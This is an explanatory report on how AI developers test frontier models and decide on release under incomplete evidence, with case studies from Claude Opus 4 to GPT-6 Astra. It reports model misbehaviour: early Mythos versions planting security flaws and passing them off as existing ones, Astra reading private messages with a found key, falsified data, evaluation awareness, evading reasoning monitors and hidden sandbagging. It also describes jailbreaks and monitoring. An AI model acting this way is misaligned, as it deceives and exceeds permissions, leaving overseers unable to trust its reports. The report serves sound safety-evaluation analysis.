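Biology tests can become outdated within months. For years, companies could argue that a model was safe because it did badly on biology questions. Researchers published LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about errors in lab instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

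Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in assessing biological risk. The company's models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either, because answering questions is very different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

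Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* comes to much the same conclusion. The research group does not think existing tests provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but considers Anthropic largely justified in adding safeguards as a precaution. A worn-out test can still remove a reason for confidence that a model is safe, but it can't provide one. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies usually don't explain why strong-looking results should indicate safety.

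When a developer replaces a test, it loses the scores it was comparing with. It can solve this by running the old and new models on both tests before retiring the old test. In this invented example, the baseline model is the last one the developer fully assessed.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 91% | 34% |
| New model | 94% | 58% |

The new model looks barely better on the old test but is 24 points ahead on the new one, a gain that the old test had no room to show. A developer that ran only the old model on the old test and the new model on the new test would compare 91% with 58%, and might conclude that the new model was weaker. When Anthropic updated its virology test, it avoided this mistake by rerunning Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on the new version.

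The comparison works only if both models are tested under the same conditions, including the format, number of attempts, computing time and graders. Anthropic's guidance warns that scores can change with the order of the answer options, or with a switch from multiple-choice to open questions.

The baseline model should also get the best elicitation available today. If it keeps its old prompts, the developer will attribute gains from better prompting to the new model. If it gets new prompts and does much better than in its original assessment, that assessment is out of date, which is a problem because the baseline model is already on sale.

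A fixed threshold from an old test doesn't carry over directly to a new one. If the threshold was 80% because that was the average expert's score, some experts have to take the new test to set its threshold. The developer also has to keep the baseline model in working order to run it on the new test for comparison.

New tests are also getting expensive. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. In July 2026, Chris Canal, the company's chief executive, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Around the time of the Hugging Face break-in, one AI company made the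 worrying suggestion of letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

### How long outside testers get

Outsiders should repeat the tests that the release decision most depends on, such as one where the model scored just below a threshold, or one of a safeguard that makes an otherwise dangerous model acceptable. They may also think of tests that the developer missed. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and OpenAI said one reason was to test models on new and challenging scenarios. These tests came too late to affect the decision to release the models.

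The Code's guide of at least 20 business days allows for designing or adapting the tests, fixing bugs, running the tests and analysing the results. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The last column converts the figures into weekdays.

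| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Reported time | Weekdays, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Under 5 |
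| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red teaming | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 |
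| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days | 6 |

None of these evaluations reached 20 business days. GPT-5 came closest, since METR received its first checkpoint exactly 20 weekdays before the release. The figures don't show a steady decline, because METR had only six days with o1-preview as early as September 2024. They cover only models with published figures, and the Code's obligations did not apply to the first few models. An evaluator with a finished set of tests may need much less than 20 days. The developers' own staff usually have longer.

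Still, three working days is very little time for a model as capable as Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, received its first checkpoint of the model on 24 January, 12 days before the release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time, a problem that more computing power would not have solved.

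### Complaints about rushed testing

The public figures end with GPT-5.5, but in July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testing groups and quickly reached its usage limits.

Such a limit affects what a test can establish. Ruling out a 0.1% success rate requires about 3,000 attempts with no successes. If each attempt takes two hours and the connection allows 20 at a time, that is 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous testing. A group with a week could support only a weaker claim.

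Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. A tester who publicly refused to endorse a rushed evaluation might not get the next model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) likewise describes an imbalance of power between AI companies and their evaluators, with no uniform rules to correct it.

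Time pressure has also affected tests inside the companies. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported the exchange in September 2026 from messages its reporters had seen. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. The employees' warning was about monitoring, not about whether the tests were long enough to give good results.

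OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

Companies have mainly responded to the complaints about access by bringing evaluators inside. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others pledged at the White House to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators.

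Outside evaluators who follow a model through training could avoid much of the timing problem, because they can design their experiments before the release candidate exists. Apollo had no time to do this for Opus 4.6. They could also catch problems before release. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that external release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests.

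But the arrangement is still voluntary, and a company can end it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or disprove. This would also make it easier to see afterwards which claims nobody had time to check.

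### What automation can speed up

AI models can now do a good part of the testing. They can play the user in thousands of long conversations, grade the answers and search for prompts that make another model misbehave. OpenAI uses AI agents to look for misalignment, alongside fixed tests and observations of its models in real use. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing a red-teaming method, probably heavily automated, that would find more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined.

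Automated graders may miss harmful information, give longer answers higher scores or favour models from their own developer. A grader might rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic therefore recommends checking graders against human experts and reporting the uncertainty. A developer could have specialists grade a few hundred of the same transcripts, oversampling those the grader passed, and use the share of misses to correct the bound.

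Automation saves the most time on running and grading large numbers of attempts. It saves less on deciding what to test, and least on laboratory trials, where people have to grow cultures and wait. Automated tests are also limited by the access that outside testers complain about, because 3,000 attempts still have to go through the same shared connection.

### When the model changes before launch

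Testing usually leads to changes in the system. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the release decision. Each fix produces a new version that the earlier tests did not cover.

Repeating every test after each fix would take too long, so a developer can prepare a smaller set of checks in advance. It runs them with identical settings on the fully tested version and the version it intends to release. If the results differ by more than the measurement error in some area, it repeats the full tests for that area. It should always rerun the attacks on any safeguard it changed, since a fix for one jailbreak may open another. The sandbagging check on Opus 4.6 also allowed comparison between versions, because its 1,000 transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots as well as the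 final version.

Small checks will miss small gains and any ability that nobody thought to test. They also take time. A developer that plans to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027, with 20 business days for full testing and five for the final checks, has to finalize the version by Monday 25 January. If it changes the model substantially in the last week, it has to delay the launch or release a version that nobody has fully tested.

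## Releasing, restricting or waiting while evidence is incomplete

Besides launching or postponing, a developer whose tests are unfinished on launch day can limit who gets the model, add safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary, or release now and commit to finishing the tests by a certain date. The table compares six options. The signatories it lists are recommendations, because most companies' frameworks don't make clear who has the final say.

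| Option | Evidence it needs | Can the developer reverse it? | Who should sign | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | Tests that put the model clearly below the threshold, and no unexplained doubts among testers | Partly: it can withdraw the model but not undo harm | Chief executive and safety officer | The tests missed something, and everyone gets the model at once |
| Release under the safeguards of the next threshold up | Proof that those safeguards work, and that the model doesn't need even stronger ones | Yes, it can relax them later | Chief executive and safety officer | Jailbreaks, blocked harmless requests, and a question nobody goes back to |
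| Vetted users first | Reasons to trust the users, and monitoring of what they do | Mostly: it can close accounts | Safety officer, with a named owner of the user list | An account leaks, or a small group doesn't reveal what the public would do |
| Release with a dated duty to finish | Enough to call the risk acceptable until that date | Yes, if withdrawal would still prevent most of the harm | Chief executive and safety officer, with the date reported to the board | The date slips, and the provisional release becomes permanent |
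| Wait | A specific test that could change the decision | Yes, apart from the lost time | Safety officer alone | The test settles nothing, or pressure to launch ends the wait |
| Withdraw | A credible sign of serious harm | Yes, it can restore the model | One person on call, with a review afterwards | It comes too late, or there is no older version to return to |

These recommendations make it easier to stop a release than to start one, because a mistaken withdrawal usually interrupts service for some days, while a mistaken release can do far more harm.

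### Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards without an answer

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it had crossed the capability threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks related to such weapons. Some outside testers also reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested.

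Anthropic was still evaluating the model on launch day. It noted that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. If that is generally true, tests are most likely to be unfinished for the models whose results matter most.

Anthropic's policy at the time required it to apply the stronger safeguards both when a model reached the threshold and when the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, included classifiers that blocked help with biological weapons, a bounty for people who reported jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold.

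The company still needed firm evidence that the safeguards worked and that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection. Its policy allowed this kind of release only if the company had ruled out the need for that higher level.

Anthropic also needed to have the safeguards ready. It had decided to build them after releasing Sonnet 3.7, when it saw that the next model might come close to the threshold. It had already offered a bounty to people who could break the new classifiers on the older model. A developer that starts this work only after a worrying test result will have to delay the release anyway.

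The protection had gaps. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had identified fixes. Stronger safeguards reduce the risk in the meantime but don't help to settle whether they are needed, and the announcement set no date for deciding that for Opus 4. In February 2026, Anthropic still placed biological risk in a "zone of ambiguity" and said its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

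### Claude Mythos: vetted users first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners that maintain important software and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity.

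Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back. The policy's thresholds cover weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking, and the company judged the catastrophic risks from the model to be low. Holding the model back seems to have been the right decision, but because Anthropic made it outside the policy, no rule stated what evidence would end the restriction.

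Anthropic had already made a smaller decision on incomplete evidence, when it let its staff use a model after a 24-hour review. This was the first time it had held a model back from general internal use for such a review. A team ran about a dozen quick tests in parallel, found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and recommended going ahead. Staff began using the model on 24 February. They then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and the review had missed the most worrying kinds. For example, when asked to find security flaws in software, early versions occasionally inserted flaws, in a sandbox, and presented them as if they had already been there.

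Anthropic explained that its automated tests could not imitate very long work sessions well, and that the 24-hour limit had encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare. Clearly dishonest actions of this kind appeared in less than 0.0002% of the model's responses, so by the 3/n rule, a team would need at least 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing one. A team can't collect that many in a short review, but it might in several weeks of monitored use by staff. Anthropic changed the model's training in response and reported that the final version was much better.

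The company planned to introduce new safeguards with a less dangerous Opus model and refine them there before releasing any model as capable as Mythos. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, called the extra time for security teams "a reasonable trade-off".

Nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and the less restricted Mythos 5 to the vetted partners. The evidence on Fable's safeguards was good but not complete. Participants in a bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic compensated with deliberately broad safeguards, which sent most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8.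 A weaker answer inconveniences a legitimate user less than a refusal does, so a developer can block more. Still, Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks.

Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over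 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

A developer can withdraw a model from some of its users only if it knows who they are. Anthropic knew who its Mythos partners were and restored access to a set of American organisations in late June, while the public had to wait.

### GPT-4o: release and rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a developer completes every planned test but has planned too few. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too geared to pleasing users. They confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

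Before OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their impressions were the only warning, because OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the test results and user feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls this "the wrong call".

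OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick because a working older version existed, but it could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user numbers look good. That is better than the old rule, but a vague doubt shouldn't block a launch indefinitely. A practical version would give testers a few days to turn their doubt into a test. A delay that short does little harm when the launch is an update to a model people already have.

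### Giving a provisional release a deadline

Opus 4's safeguards were provisional, with no date for a final decision. A developer that releases a model with tests still running should name the missing test, who is responsible for it and when it will be finished. It should also decide in advance what happens if the date passes without a result, for example that access is automatically limited to vetted users again. Otherwise, staff have to argue for withdrawing a product that customers already depend on, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong.

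Anthropic has accepted a deadline of this kind for models it uses internally. If it determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The EU's interim report also has a deadline, but it applies only to the paperwork. Missing either deadline does not automatically take the model out of use.

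Waiting needs a deadline. A long laboratory trial, like the one Anthropic supported on biological risk, may produce a lot of evidence about a model that no longer matters much by the time it ends. Waiting makes sense when a specific test could change the decision and will finish soon.

### A decision in numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is over a capability threshold. Releasing a model that is over the threshold causes an expected loss of 1,000, in any unit. Delaying the release to run one more test causes a loss of 10, and the test catches 90% of models over the threshold.

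Releasing now has an expected cost of

0.05 × 1,000 = 50

Waiting costs 10 for the delay, plus the loss from a dangerous model that the test misses:

10 + 0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 15

Waiting is therefore much cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance p that the model is over the threshold satisfies

p × 1,000 = 10 + p × 0.10 × 1,000

which gives p = 10 / 900, or about 1.1%. Above that, the developer should run the test. In general, the break-even chance is the cost of delay divided by the loss that the test would prevent if the model were dangerous. If the delay cost only 1, as it might for a small update, the break-even chance would be about 0.1%.

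Even a poor test can be worth running. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a test that catches only a quarter of dangerous models would cut the expected loss from 50 to 47.5, including the loss from delay.

By the same numbers, if the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is over the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.5%, which is below the break-even point. Another test of the same quality and cost would then not be worth the delay.

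The other options need a few more invented assumptions.

| Option | Further assumption | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | None | 50 |
| Wait for the test | None | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Release under stronger safeguards | They cost 5 in blocked harmless requests and prevent 80% of the loss | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Vetted users first, while the test runs | The delay costs only 6, and the vetted users add an expected loss of 1 | 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 |
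| Release now, with the test due in a month | The harm would build up evenly over a year, and the developer withdraws the model if the test catches it | 4.2 + 4.6 = about 9 |

The last option has the lowest expected loss because the developer avoids the delay and is exposed to the full risk for only one month. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that harm builds up slowly, as it may with sycophantic advice. If one attacker could get everything they needed in the first week, the test would come too late, and the expected loss would be close to 50. Withdrawing a model also causes a loss. If that loss were 100, it would add 4.5 to the expected total.

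Every option except plain release costs between 9 and 15. Small changes in the assumptions would change their order, so the calculation supports taking some precaution much more strongly than it supports any particular one.

### Limits of the calculation

The calculation assumes that the test never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 20% of safe models, and each false alarm cost a further 30 in delay and extra testing, waiting would cost 20.7 instead of 15, and the break-even chance would rise to about 1.8%. A larger problem is that about four in five alarms would be false, because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones in this example. Staff who have seen several false alarms may start to ignore alarms. The calculation also leaves out the cost of a true alarm, after which the developer would have to build safeguards or give up the release.

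Nobody knows the 5% either, but a developer can use a range, such as 0.5% to 20%. At the low end, waiting is worse than releasing by 5.5. At the high end, releasing is worse than waiting by 170. The developer can see which mistake would be worse without knowing the exact chance, but it does need a rough idea of the loss. If the loss were 100 instead of 1,000, the break-even chance would be about 11%, and releasing would be the better choice at 5%.

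A small chance of a disaster from which a company or a society doesn't recover can have the same expected loss, say 50, as a certain loss of 50 from which it does. A developer can still release next month if it waits, but it can't undo a catastrophe after release, so it has a reason to wait even somewhat below the break-even point.

If a rival is about to release a similar model with weak safeguards, part of the loss will happen whatever the first developer does. With these numbers, waiting is still better if the developer's own release would add more than about 22% of the loss. Otherwise, releasing is better. But if several companies do this calculation, each can conclude that its own share is small enough to justify release, and together they cause the whole loss.

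### Open-weight releases

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The developer's classifiers run on its own servers and don't come with the download. Users can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and the developer can't see how they use it.

Anthropic protected the weights of Opus 4 with those 100 controls because anyone who obtained the weights could use the model without its other safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone that access.

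Most of the options in the first table are then unavailable, and the developer has to choose between publishing and waiting. The developer cannot withdraw the model, and a deadline for finishing the tests is of little use when nobody can act on the result. In the example, releasing the model with the test due in a month would cost 50 instead of about 9. Vetted access works only until someone shares the file.

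Evidence for publishing a model's weights also has to stay valid for longer. In the earlier buffer example, a released model with a score of 50 gains 1 point a month from better prompts and tools and could reach the danger threshold after 14 months. A company that hosts the model can test it again before then and add safeguards. A company that has published the weights can't add safeguards to the copies people have already downloaded. At the same rate of improvement, the model would have to score no more than 4 at release to stay below the threshold for five years.

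That is too strict if much stronger models are freely available by then, because releasing the old one would add little risk. The same argument can justify publishing a model today if people can already download others that are equally dangerous. A rival's model offered only through an API doesn't count, because the rival can still block requests and close accounts.

Before publishing weights, a developer should test a version without safeguards and fine-tune it for the dangerous task, as a capable attacker would. The developer can also offer the model through an API for some months first, which shows how people use it but not what they could do after changing it. The board should approve the final decision, because the company cannot reverse it.

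### Who has to prove what

When tests show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below the thresholds, so Opus 4 got stronger safeguards while it was unclear whether the model met that standard. Since February 2026, the company has instead recommended that all AI developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't lead to catastrophic harm, but it does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

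Anthropic now commits to delaying its work in only two cases, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if every competitor that has one can show it has contained the risk but Anthropic has not yet matched them. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The case for putting the burden on developers starts from their incentives. A company bears the losses from a delay, but other people suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model. Suppose that the developer in the example would bear only 2% of the loss of 1,000. Its expected loss would then be 1 if it released and about 10 if it waited, so it would release, although waiting is far better for society as a whole. The company also knows more about the model than anyone else and can run tests that outsiders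 can't. If doubtful results count in the developer's favour, it has less reason to improve its elicitation.

Opponents of this rule reply that nobody can prove a model safe. Even thousands of trials without a failure cannot rule out a small failure rate, so a strict rule could amount to a ban. Anthropic points to a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Delay also leaves defenders with unfixed flaws for longer, and a company that waits alone lets less careful rivals set the pace. Anthropic changed its policy mainly because of the concern about rivals.

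A government order led to the suspension of Fable 5 before the evidence was complete. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws. All of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If this is right, users lost the model for almost three weeks over a capability already available in other products. But these findings come from the company that lost sales, and the government could not have known them on 12 June. The law firm note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

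The two sides disagree less about reversible releases than about irreversible ones. If a developer can withdraw a model before it does much harm, it seems enough to ask for a plausible case for safety, good monitoring and a date for the missing tests. Anyone who wants a longer delay should be able to name the test it is for. If withdrawal would come too late, as with open weights or a model that could help with a mass-casualty weapon, the developer should have to show that the model is below the threshold or that its safeguards hold. Rival models weaken the case for this stricter requirement only if they are as dangerous and as easy to get.

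In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's standards. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed the decision but said safety should not be "left purely in the hands of the developers" and that independent regulators approved by governments should verify it, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, went further and called it "kind of crazy" that companies were still developing these capabilities after that summer's incidents.

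## The GPT-6 Astra releases of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of preliminary test results, released it four weeks later with restrictions, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and then released GPT-6.2. OpenAI published its evidence on GPT-6 Astra in a long system card, so outsiders can compare what the company knew with what it decided.

The delay concerned the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

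- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

### The warning of 7 August

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It was still running benchmarks and had not yet arranged the tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations that it promised in the announcement. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

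OpenAI delayed Astra's release. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so the decision was the company's own. Anthropic had faced similar doubt about Claude Opus 4 but had its stronger safeguards ready on launch day, whereas OpenAI still had to build some of Astra's.

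### The training pause

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company was also holding back its largest planned training run.

The pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which showed that the safeguards around OpenAI's research systems were too weak. OpenAI maintains that Astra was not involved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused part of its AI development over safety. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, but on that date the company was still calling its evidence preliminary.

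Before the break-in, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which a model used tools. Afterward, it required such monitoring for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

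OpenAI still lacked evidence that its larger models would behave well. It ran smaller training runs and tests to gather some, and promised to revise its framework. It did not say what result or date would end the hold. On 28 August it restarted the large run, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

### Confirming the rating

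On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. The score was probably inflated, because Astra had memorized older flaws from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

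The strongest evidence came from testing in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

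Results from Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for offensive hacking ability, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for a High rating, since the threshold for the stricter rating refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's own experts had tested only a browser and an operating system. It chose the stricter rating, which seems right because a failure in Irregular's tests doesn't negate a success in OpenAI's.

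### The release of 3 September

OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The release combined two of the options described earlier. Everyone got the model under the safeguards for the Critical level, but only approved users could do advanced security work with it.

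In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a program proving that a security flaw is exploitable. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue users were to get access later.

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of difficult hacking prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found some that got Astra to help write attacks, and the company added countermeasures. One part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a data-centre graphics chip.

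OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if the model itself misbehaves. The monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It can't link some requests from software developers into a single history, so it can't pause them automatically.

OpenAI regards Astra's good behaviour as its main protection and the monitor as a second layer. Its system card described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the main results behind this claim. Apollo Research ran the last test, and OpenAI ran the others.

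| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed a command that an automatic reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted bait during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Took a seriously objectionable action in simulated coding work | 73 of 54,218 tasks | 34 of 54,218 tasks |
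| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

OpenAI based the coding test on real tasks from its own employees and used an AI model to simulate the tools' replies. In one of the 34 serious cases, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a service's secret key and used the key to read workplace messages without asking for permission.

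### What was missing at launch

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction. OpenAI's coding simulation had the same problem to a lesser degree. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

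Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. Monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When testers told the models to control the style or content of this text, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains of moderate length and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. In another test, testers told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote down less of its reasoning, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still detected every attack.

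The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take humans up to 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not have time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent.

These findings also make some of the tests of Astra's abilities less reliable. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming.

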